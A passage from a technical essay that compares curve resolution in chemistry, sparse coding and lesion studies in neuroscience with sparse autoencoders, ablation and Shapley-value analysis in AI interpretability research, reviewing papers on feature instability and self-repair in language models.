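The same concentrations and spectra must now fit both tables, except that each substance has its own multiplier in the second. P's multiplier has to be 1. If Q's multiplier is $q$, the right-hand column gives $t + q(1-t) = 0.5$ and $t + q(2-t) = 1$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $q = 0.5$, and then $t = 0$, which removes the ambiguity without a reference sample. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 that under fairly general conditions a three-way table has only one decomposition of this kind, apart from the order and scale of its parts.

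### Sparse coding in visual neuroscience

Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked in 1996 why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular places and angles. They supposed that the brain describes a scene with a few active cells out of many. To see what that would imply, they took small patches of natural photographs, wrote each patch $I$ as a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i$, and searched for the patterns and weights that minimise:

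$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the error in reproducing the patch. The second is a penalty on the weights, where $S$ can be as simple as the absolute value, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The program had no built-in information about edges, but the patterns it learned were short edges at various positions, angles and scales, much like the stimuli that so-called simple cells respond to.

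This is the chemists' equation with different constraints. The weights correspond to concentrations and the patterns to pure spectra, but either may be negative, so it is mainly sparsity that rules out the unwanted choices of $T$. If two patterns rarely occur together, replacing them with two blends means that an image that needed one pattern now needs both blends, which raises the penalty. In a 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field also allowed more patterns than pixels, whereas chemists almost never allow more substances than wavelengths. The set of patterns, now usually called a dictionary, is then overcomplete, so many combinations of patterns can reproduce the same image even when the dictionary is known.

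*EB-gMCR* (2025), a curve-resolution paper, presents these problems as one equation with different unknowns. The problem is sparse coding if the dictionary is known, and non-negative factorization if the factors must be non-negative and the number of components is fixed. Each field has its own theorems about when the solution is unique, and a theorem from one field doesn't automatically apply in another.

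### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder applies the idea to the activations of a trained network. The researcher picks a layer of a language model, runs a large amount of text through the model, and stores the layer's activations at each position as a list of numbers $x$. An encoder turns this list into a longer one, $f$, and a decoder tries to recover the original. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*:

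$$f=\sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W^{\text{dec}}f+b^{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ makes every entry of $f$ zero or positive. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\,\mathcal{S}(f)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ penalises codes with many active entries. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the hope is that each direction is a feature of the model. To find out what a feature represents, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most, or gives them to another language model to summarise.

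The chemists' equation also describes a table of activations. Each position in the text corresponds to a sample, each hidden unit to a wavelength, the entries of $f$ to the concentrations, and the decoder's directions to the pure spectra. Unlike pure spectra, however, the directions can have negative entries, and there are many more of them than hidden units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (October 2023) split a layer of 512 units in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features.

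Olshausen and Field searched for the best weights separately for each image. An autoencoder's encoder computes the weights with one multiplication and a cut-off, which makes the method fast enough to use on billions of words. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites research from 2010 showing that such simple encoders are poor at finding sparse codes even when the dictionary is known.

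Researchers who use sparse autoencoders on language models openly acknowledge a debt to neuroscience for sparse coding. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call their task equivalent to sparse dictionary learning and cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, the summary of the Bricken paper, credits earlier work in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics. Meanwhile, neuroscientists were building their own sparse autoencoders. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes one that splits the activity of single dopamine neurons into a part for the value of a stimulus and a part for its salience, and says that such networks were applied to language models later.

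### Superposition and its earlier relatives

A hypothesis called superposition gives a reason to expect more features than units. A layer with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a rectified unit turns into zero. When two features are active together with strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead. The scheme therefore works well only if features are seldom active at the same time, which sparse coding also requires.

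Parts of this idea date from the 1980s. Geoffrey Hinton argued in 1981 that a network's representations need not line up with its individual units, and by 1989 Simon Thorpe was writing about how a group of units can represent more things than it has units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects units that respond to several unrelated things with similar findings in the brain, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. An informal note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread compares superposition with distributed representations in neuroscience, with the caveats that it is based on limited knowledge of that literature and does not claim to be novel.

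Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, criticised the field more sharply in 2023, as part of a wider argument that it is insular. Machine learning researchers had been studying "entanglement", the mixing of several concepts in one unit, since at least 2012. Casper thought the 2017 and 2020 papers by Chris Olah and colleagues describing such units engaged too little with that work, which the 2020 paper mentioned without a citation. The new terms "polysemanticity" and "superposition" then left two groups working on the same problem under different names. Arora and colleagues had already used both "polysemous" and "superposition" for word meanings in 2016. Casper accepted that Olah's group knew the entanglement literature, and that a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues discussed related work much more thoroughly. But he criticised another 2022 paper for presenting competition between units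 as newer than it was.

One reader replied that reframing and reinventing ideas can be valuable, and that Casper had caricatured the case for it. Another found words like "reinventing" and "renaming" far too strong, but was discussing Casper's comparison of mechanistic interpretability with program synthesis.

The charge about entanglement is fair on citation but only partly right on substance, because disentanglement and superposition pose similar but distinct problems. Disentanglement research usually looks for few enough factors that each can have its own unit, so a change of axes can in principle separate them. Under superposition there are more features than units, so no change of axes is enough, and the mathematics is that of overcomplete dictionaries.

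In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can disentangle factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the data and the model, because different sets of factors can produce identical data. Nelson and colleagues, including Locatello, compare the instability of sparse autoencoders to this result.

### Features from different training runs

If features are real parts of the model, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), an early and encouraging report, found that its training runs were robust to the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights.

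Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found otherwise. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both runs used the same eight billion tokens (words or word fragments) in the same order, and only the random seed differed. They then paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, separately for the encoder and the decoder. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each, meaning that the directions were within about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a match this close is unlikely to occur by chance. Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still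 appeared in no other run. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, two runs shared 30%.

Many of the features found in only one run still had clear descriptions. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of foreign words.

Paulo and Belrose also found that older autoencoders, with an ordinary penalty in place of TopK, were more stable, which probably explains the 2024 result. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the two types on GPT-2 and found that the more stable type reproduced activations less accurately. With the ordinary penalty, 81% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of other runs, and the autoencoder reproduced 83% of the variance in the activations. A TopK autoencoder with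 about as many active features reproduced 89%, but 52% of its features were stable.

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders, identical except for the random seed. About a tenth of the features were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. These tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. More training reduced the unstable share to about 8% and no further.

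The missing features changed direction from run to run, but together they filled much the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues call this basis ambiguity. It corresponds to the chemists' $T$ acting on one group of features. Similarly, the programs that estimated rate constants disagreed about each constant but agreed about certain combinations. A simulation with 100 artificial features supported this explanation. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions and reappeared in nearly every run, while the other 20 shared a plane and reappeared about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

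Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features each, and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of the added features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, so it had been missing information. Others overlapped with existing features and made the reconstruction worse until the researchers removed the existing ones. Features in large dictionaries could still combine several concepts. When the team trained a second autoencoder on the first one's directions, a feature for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

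Their explanation is that the sparsity penalty can favour combining features. A small dictionary may describe a blue square with one feature for "blue" and another for "square". A larger one has room for a single "blue square" feature, which the penalty favours because it needs one active entry instead of two. Sparsity can mislead a chemist in the same way, since the sparsest solution to the two-sample example treats each mixture as a pure substance.

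The amount of training data affects the features a sparse autoencoder learns more than how well it reconstructs activations. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference after 5 million tokens, but only 2% of features matched the reference's by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. After 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Two full-sized runs would not match perfectly either, so these figures should be compared with a baseline well below 100%. Even so, good reconstruction is evidently weak evidence that the features would stay the same with more data.

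It may not show that they are correct either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features. Three of four leading types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. On real activations, they compared trained autoencoders with versions in which either the directions or the patterns of activation were held to random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the trained ones.

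Nelson and colleagues worked out the conditions under which two runs must agree: reconstruction is accurate, features that are active together have nearly perpendicular directions, and features occur in varied enough combinations that no two always appear together. They also proved that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee agreement, because the same directions can describe the same activations with different codes. On Pythia-160M, standard TopK runs had fairly similar dictionaries, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only 40% of the features active in either run on a given input were active in both.

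Allowing negative codes raised that overlap to 63%. In chemistry, dropping the non-negativity constraint would widen the range of solutions, but an autoencoder without negative codes needs two opposite directions to represent any quantity that can be positive or negative. A more powerful encoder raised the overlap to 99.7% on the easier of two artificial data sets but lowered it to 38% on the real model. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is training, which can stop at a good solution instead of the best one. That would differ from the problem in chemistry, where competing solutions can fit the data equally well and a longer search would not distinguish between them.

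### Comparison with simple probes

An unstable dictionary might still be useful in practice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no classification problems, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each problem, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the answer from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. Some probes used the raw activations, and others used up to 128 autoencoder features, chosen because they differed most between the two classes.

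The researchers avoided the common practice of trying many versions of a new method and reporting the best test score, which exaggerates its performance. For each problem, they used validation data to choose one method, first from five ordinary kinds of probe and then from the same five plus the autoencoder probes, and compared the results on separate test data. With plenty of examples, an autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 problems, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average score. Adding them also gave no average gain when data were scarce or classes were imbalanced. In head-to-head comparisons, the autoencoder probes did not beat logistic regression when examples were mislabelled, and they often did worse when the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs, for instance because they were in another language.

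Similarly, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar inputs. The team then gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

In the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers replied that these results matter little to anyone who wants autoencoders only for discovering features, and that using the same layer for every problem may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. The first reply is a good one, because a probe can find only what someone has thought to label, and people worried about a model's safety may not know what to look for. But instability also harms discovery more than other uses, since there is no label to check a discovered feature against.

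### Chemical remedies for sparse autoencoders

Curve resolution is almost absent from this research. Neither Gerasimov and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues cite a paper on it, although both study the problem it is known for. The existing links come from other fields. *EB-gMCR* brings sparse coding into chemistry. The mathematical paper *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) cites many chemists, including Bruce Kowalski. The engineering paper *Identifiability of degradation severities from condition-monitoring records* (2026) cites Manne's 1995 paper and several by Sawall. The chemists' methods count as unused in AI safety, although researchers there have rediscovered the ambiguity under another name.

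The chemists' practice of reporting a range of solutions instead of one would transfer to sparse autoencoders, with some loss. Chemists can draw the area of feasible solutions because they have only three or four substances. For 16,384 features, the map would have 16,383 dimensions. A workable substitute is to train several autoencoders and publish how often each feature reappears, as Gerasimov and colleagues have shown. They also pooled the features from many runs and built a new dictionary from the most reliable ones, with almost no loss in reconstruction. However, a set of runs shows only the solutions that training happens to reach. Programs that all start from similar assumptions could give similar results and miss most of the range.

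Chemists also change the experiment when two substances always rise and fall together. AI researchers have an advantage here because they choose the text. If "Einstein" and "physics" nearly always occur together in the training data, researchers can easily add passages that contain one without the other. Nelson and colleagues' condition on varied combinations suggests that this should help.

The check that chemists value most, measuring the pure substance to confirm a recovered spectrum, has no counterpart in language models, because nobody can make a model represent one feature and nothing else. The closest substitute is to compare activations on two prompts that differ in a single word, but the difference includes everything else the word changed, such as grammar, tone and the likely next word. One could use probes to fix some of the dictionary's directions in advance, much as Sawall and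 colleagues fix a known spectrum. But a probe's direction is itself an estimate from labelled examples, and an error in it would spread to the features fitted around it. Rate laws don't help either, because no known law governs how a feature's strength should change from one word to the next.

Three-way data might make a reference unnecessary, since the uniqueness theorems don't require one. The extra tables could come from running the same text through versions of a model saved at different stages of training. For the theorems to apply, each feature would have to keep the same direction and pattern of activity across versions and change only in overall strength, by a factor that differs from feature to feature. Training probably changes the directions too. With enough versions, researchers could generally detect this problem, because a three-way model with wrong assumptions would fail to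 fit all the tables at once. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can fit its single table well even with the wrong features.

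## Lesion studies and Shapley values in neuroscience, and ablation in AI models

A network can represent a feature without using it, so a correct list of features does not show which parts produce a given behaviour. Neuroscientists have long studied this by damaging or silencing part of a brain, which they call lesioning. AI researchers do the same to models and call it ablation. In both fields, removing one part at a time can give the wrong answer. A group of researchers in Israel worked on a remedy from 2000.

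### Why single lesions mislead

If damage to a brain region impairs an ability, the region was apparently necessary for it. Recordings of brain activity alone can't establish this, because a region may be active during a task without contributing to it. A more careful design, the double dissociation, compares two regions. If damage to one impairs speech but not memory, and damage to the other impairs memory but not speech, the regions seem to have separate functions.

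Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, review several ways this reasoning fails. Damage in one place can change activity in distant, intact regions, even those with no direct connection to it. This effect, called diaschisis, means that the deficit may come from an undamaged region. In the Sprague effect, first described in cats, one lesion impairs a behaviour and a second lesion elsewhere restores it, so the first region can't have been strictly necessary. Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. If two regions can do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless.

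Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?* (NIPS 2000), built a ten-neuron network designed to mislead simpler methods. Single lesions missed three neurons with overlapping functions. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance gave a high score to a neuron with no real influence. Their algorithm used lesions of many neurons at once. It assigned each neuron a contribution, added up the contributions of the intact neurons, and used a fitted curve to convert the total into a predicted performance. After training on 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions, its predictions on a test set had a correlation of 0.9978 with the network's actual performance. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, tested the approach thoroughly on networks that control simulated agents. They concluded that single lesions are inadequate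 even for simple neural systems.

Fakhar and Hilgetag's experiment shows why, in a network small enough to trace. They evolved a network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It played modestly well, with an average score of 337 against 148 for random play. One output node, node 0, stood for "do nothing" and had an inhibitory connection to itself. Cutting that connection did more damage than any other single lesion, but removing the whole node, along with all 11 of its connections, did no harm.

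One of the inputs excites node 0, and the self-connection limits the node's activity. Without the self-connection, node 0 overrides the other outputs and the player freezes. Cutting that input as well restores normal play, which is a Sprague effect. The weights were fixed throughout, so the recovery involved no relearning.

### The Shapley value of a neuron

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues defined a neuron's contribution as the number that gave the best predictions, so it depended on their choice of prediction formula. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) instead took a definition from game theory. Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how the members of a coalition could fairly divide what they earn together. In their multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, Keinan and colleagues treat the parts of a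 network as the players, and the worth $v(S)$ of a coalition $S$ is the network's performance when the parts in $S$ are intact and the others have lesions.

Imagine starting with every part lesioned and restoring them one at a time. Each part gets credit for the change in performance when it returns. This credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all $n!$ orders of the $n$ parts:

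$$\gamma_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is one order, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts that return before part $i$.

The argument for this formula is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- The values add up to the performance of the intact network (taking the fully lesioned network's performance as zero).
- Two parts that make the same difference to every coalition have the same value.
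- A part that never makes a difference has a value of zero.
- If the performance measure is the sum of two others, each part's value is the sum of its values for those two.

If either of two units is enough for a score of 1, removing one leaves the score at 1. Single lesions therefore give each unit a credit of 0, although the score comes from the two of them. In Shapley's calculation, whichever unit is restored first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each unit comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a value of 0.5.

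Now suppose that the network needs both units. The unit that returns second gets all the credit, and the average is again 0.5. The Shapley value therefore can't distinguish two backups from two indispensable partners, which single lesions do easily. Keinan and colleagues added a measure of interaction to fill this gap. It takes the value of the pair as a single player and subtracts each unit's value when the other has a lesion:

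| | Either unit is enough | Both units are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one unit | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each unit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |

Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know how components interact as well as their Shapley values. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, removing only one won't stop the behaviour, however high that component's Shapley value.

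Testing every combination of lesions is impractical for large networks. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, and 256 parts have about 10⁷⁷. Early versions of the analysis required the network's performance to be measured or estimated for every combination. In 2006 *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* introduced variants for large networks. The usual shortcut is to restore the parts in a random order and repeat this for a sample of orders. Restoring $n$ parts in one order takes about $n$ tests and gives one estimate for every part. In the redundant pair, each estimate is either 0 or 1, so after $m$ random orders the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, or about 0.016 for 1,000 orders. A part whose contribution varies more from one coalition to another needs more orders for the same precision.

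### Worm neurons and yeast genes

*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) applied the method to data from 1991 on the worm *C. elegans*. Cornelia Bargmann and Robert Horvitz had destroyed some of the worms' sensory neurons with a laser, placed the worms on a plate with an attractive chemical on one side, and counted how many times they reached the chemical instead of a control spot. The data covered eight pairs of neurons and 31 of the 256 possible combinations of lesions. Kaufman and colleagues used a regression model to predict the results for the other 225. The model explained 65–80% of the variance in measurements not used to fit it, depending on the chemical.

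A pair of neurons called ASE contributed most for all four chemicals in the analysis, as the original experimenters had concluded. The new result was that a pair called ASH had a negative value, meaning that worms would on average find the chemical more easily without it. This is consistent with later experiments, which had shown that ASH helps worms avoid toxic substances. The interaction between the two pairs was negative for three of the four chemicals, so each pair contributed less when the other was intact. Most of the scores are predictions, which makes the ranking of the minor neurons less certain than that of ASE, although averaging over many combinations cancels some of the error.

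*Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* (Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues, 2008) measured how much single lesions miss, using a computer model of yeast metabolism in which any combination of 619 genes could be removed. For overall growth, single knockouts missed about a third of the contributing genes, but the genes they found accounted for up to 96% of the total contribution. Single knockouts did much worse on specific tasks, such as making one particular amino acid. For some of these tasks, they found only 20% of the contributing genes, which accounted for 40% of the total contribution. Across all tasks, single knockouts identified a function for 148 genes, and multiple knockouts did so for 341.

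The difference probably arises because growth requires all of the cell's products, so a gene that is essential for any of them is essential for growth. A specific product can often be made by other routes. If neural networks are similar, ablating one part at a time could be adequate for finding the parts that matter to a model's overall performance but poor for finding those behind a particular behaviour, which is what AI safety researchers are usually interested in.

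### Neuron Shapley and SHAP

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) calculated the same value for the filters of image classifiers, which are units that apply the same weights at every position in an image. Their formula averages over subsets of filters instead of orders, which gives the same result. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images.

Their main advance was scale, as the classifier Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, compared with eight pairs of neurons in the worm. Two shortcuts made this feasible, each reducing the work by roughly a factor of ten. The first was to stop removing filters in a given order once the network no longer worked, since removing more could hardly change its performance. The second was a bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of trials among many options. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on each filter's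 value and runs more tests only on filters that could still fall on either side of the cut-off for the top 100.

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Shapley values also identified the filters critical for recognising a particular kind of object, such as a zebra, better than single lesions did. They can also help repair a network. In one that classified faces by gender, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, with only a small loss on the original data.

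The neuroscience papers already contained the cooperative game, the Shapley value, its axioms and the objection to single lesions. Ghorbani and Zou present Neuron Shapley as a new framework and mention one earlier use of Shapley values for neurons, to prune relatively small models. None of their 46 references is to Keinan and colleagues. Neuron Shapley therefore counts as a reinvention, though in machine learning generally and not in AI safety.

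Ghorbani and Zou do not cite the older papers, but they do cite *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko single out Keinan and colleagues' method among the few applications of the Shapley value in machine learning. The omission probably did little harm to the main results, since the older papers had no method for 17,000 units. But Ghorbani and Zou could have used the interaction measure to find out which of their critical filters back each other up.

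SHAP, a popular tool that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses Shapley values to explain a model's predictions. The players are the model's inputs instead of its internal parts. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had used inputs as players seven years earlier, and they justified it with a version of the redundant pair. In the expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value leaves the answer at 1, so hiding one input at a time makes both seem irrelevant. If both values are hidden and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that the answer is 1 is three quarters. Knowing both values raises this chance by a quarter, which the Shapley value splits equally, so each input gets credit for an eighth.

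*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), the forerunner of SHAP, used Shapley values to connect several existing methods for explaining predictions. One was LIME, which approximates a model near a single prediction. The connection justified choices in these methods that had been arbitrary. Unifying the methods was new, but Shapley values and their application to inputs were older. The lesion researchers have a weaker claim to credit for SHAP than for Neuron Shapley, because they studied internal parts rather than inputs and had themselves taken the value from Shapley.

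### Replacement values

Removing part of a running model means replacing its output with another value. Activation patching, used in the earlier Eiffel Tower and Colosseum example, takes that value from a chosen second prompt. Other common replacements are zero, the average over many inputs, and the value from an unrelated text (called resample ablation). The choice of replacement can greatly change the effect.

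Suppose that a unit's activation is 6 when a statement is true and 4 when it is false, and that later parts of the model respond in proportion. Setting the activation to zero then pushes the model towards "false" instead of just deleting the information. On a true statement, the activation falls by 6, three times as much as it would if the statement were changed to a false one. On a false statement, it falls from 4 to 0, so the ablation strengthens the correct answer.

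Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these choices on one scale. For a pair of prompts with opposite answers, let $m$ be the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ the other prompt's activation minus this one's. Replacing the activation with $v$ then amounts to a dose of:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

At a dose of +1 the activation is unchanged, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the two answers, and at −1 it has its value from the opposite prompt. In the example, setting the activation to zero is a dose of −5 for the true statement and +5 for the false one. Setting every unit to zero gives each one a different dose, so the effects are hard to compare.

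The Israeli researchers had encountered this problem in 2003. In networks that controlled simulated agents, the contributions they calculated depended strongly on how they silenced a neuron. Their solution, informational lesioning, treated a lesion as noise in a communication channel and varied the amount of noise from large to arbitrarily small. Smaller lesions gave more accurate predictions, and as the lesions shrank, the contributions approached fixed limits. The researchers took these limits to represent each neuron's importance in the intact network.

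Both methods replace an all-or-nothing lesion with an adjustable one, but their mathematics differs. The 2003 method controls how much information gets through, while the dose also has a direction, towards one answer or the other. Like informational lesioning, attribution patching estimates importance from very small changes. Small changes don't solve the problem of redundancy, because slightly weakening one of two backups has no more effect than removing it. The Israeli researchers therefore still combined lesions of several neurons.

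### Compensation in language models

Each layer of a transformer adds to the values in a running list of numbers, and the last step converts that list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next word. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a layer adds directly to the predicted word's score. One would expect removing the layer to lower the score by at least that much, because later layers also lose any information it supplied.

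McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing a layer from a language model often lowers the score of the predicted word by much less than the layer had contributed. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts about facts, and removed each layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some later blocks of hidden units had been lowering the predicted word's score, and these now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed.

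McGrath and colleagues' model showed this behaviour even though it had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups. Earlier researchers had seen the same behaviour in the small model GPT-2 and suspected that dropout caused it.

Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Models from several families compensated for the loss, but incompletely and to a degree that varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes a model overcompensated and did better without the head.

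They attributed perhaps 30% of the compensation to a step that rescales the running list to a standard size. Suppose the list has a length of 4 in the direction of the predicted word and 3 in an unrelated direction, so its total length is 5. After rescaling, the word's score is 4/5, or 0.8. If the total length stayed at 5, removing a head that supplied 1 of the 4 would reduce the score to 3/5, or 0.6. But the removal also shortens the list to about 4.24, so the score is 3/4.24, or 0.71. Rescaling therefore offsets about half of the loss, even though no other part of the network has changed what it does.

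Rushing and Nanda thought that compensation was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does: the parts that seem to take over were already opposing the removed part, and removing it releases them. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two hidden units accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose to these core units gradually and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each of 81 later directions, most of them single units. If a part switched on only when the core failed, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 had a reliable response along a straight line:

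$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the part contributes independently of the core, and the slope $\gamma_r$ (not a Shapley value here) is how strongly it responds to the core. The slope was negative for 52 of the 68 parts, so they opposed the core, and opposed it less as its signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, explaining 65–91% of the variance.

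This is good evidence against a hidden emergency mechanism, at least for this task. It is less clear how far the result generalizes, because Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose outputs promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, and the straight line held only for doses between +1 and −1. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The estimates may differ partly because Rushing and Nanda measured the score of one word, while Ahmad and colleagues measured the gap between two answers.

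The lesion literature had predicted some of this. By 2000, the proceedings of a machine learning conference included a warning that a part can matter even if removing it does little. One theory of the Sprague effect is that a lesion releases a competing region from inhibition, or removes a source of inhibition. Fakhar and Hilgetag showed in 2022 that such effects need no relearning, a year before McGrath and colleagues described their result as surprising. Ahmad and colleagues' explanation also relies on the release of existing opposition, but in their case the release reduces the effect of the first lesion, whereas the Sprague effect requires a second lesion. The older work did not predict that the compensation would be as large as 70%, or which layers would provide it. McGrath and colleagues also drew the main practical lesson, that a small effect is weak evidence that a part is unimportant,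 so ignoring the older literature at most delayed AI researchers.

### Multi-lesion analysis of a large language model

In 2025, neuroscientists including Claus Hilgetag, who had also worked on the 2004 paper, applied their method to the large language model Mixtral 8x7B (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*). Each of the model's 32 layers has eight alternative blocks of hidden units, called experts, and a router chooses two of them for each token. The researchers calculated Shapley values for all 256 experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Using 1,000 random orders, they tested roughly 256,000 damaged versions of the model, which took almost nine days on a single graphics processor.

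One expert in the first layer was important for every task. Removing it reduced average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven in that layer made little difference. The researchers then used the values from the arithmetic tasks to choose which experts to remove during a test on school mathematics problems, on which the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 least important experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single important one. Removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The ranking was less reliable at the bottom. Removing the lowest expert slightly improved accuracy, but removing the lowest five reduced it by 4% on average.

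They also tested the assumption behind Garson's algorithm, that large weights indicate importance. In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the size of a hidden unit's weights had almost no correlation with its Shapley value when the network had just enough units for the task. The correlation was high when training penalised large weights. An analyst would therefore need to know how a network was trained before using its weights to judge which units are important.

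AI safety researchers have made little use of multi-lesion Shapley analysis, and an obvious reason is the amount of computation it needs. A model has far more attention heads and hidden units than experts, which are large blocks. Ghorbani and Zou's shortcuts would help if researchers only needed to find the most important parts, but a safety researcher may be looking for a part that matters only in rare situations. Dixit and colleagues point out that the values show what a part contributes but not how. They also left the interactions between experts for later work. Their evidence of redundancy comes from removing groups of experts, so it doesn't identify which experts can replace which others.

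## Brain decoding and similarity analysis, and probes of AI models

Ablation can show that a model needs a part for some task, but not what information the part carries. To find that out, neuroscientists train a classifier to predict from brain activity what a person is seeing or doing. AI researchers train the same kind of classifier on a network's activations and call it a probe. Both fields also compare whole brains or networks with each other, without choosing a variable in advance. Neuroscientists used both kinds of method first, and AI researchers adopted the calculations some years before they adopted the precautions that go with them.

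### Classifiers trained on brains and networks

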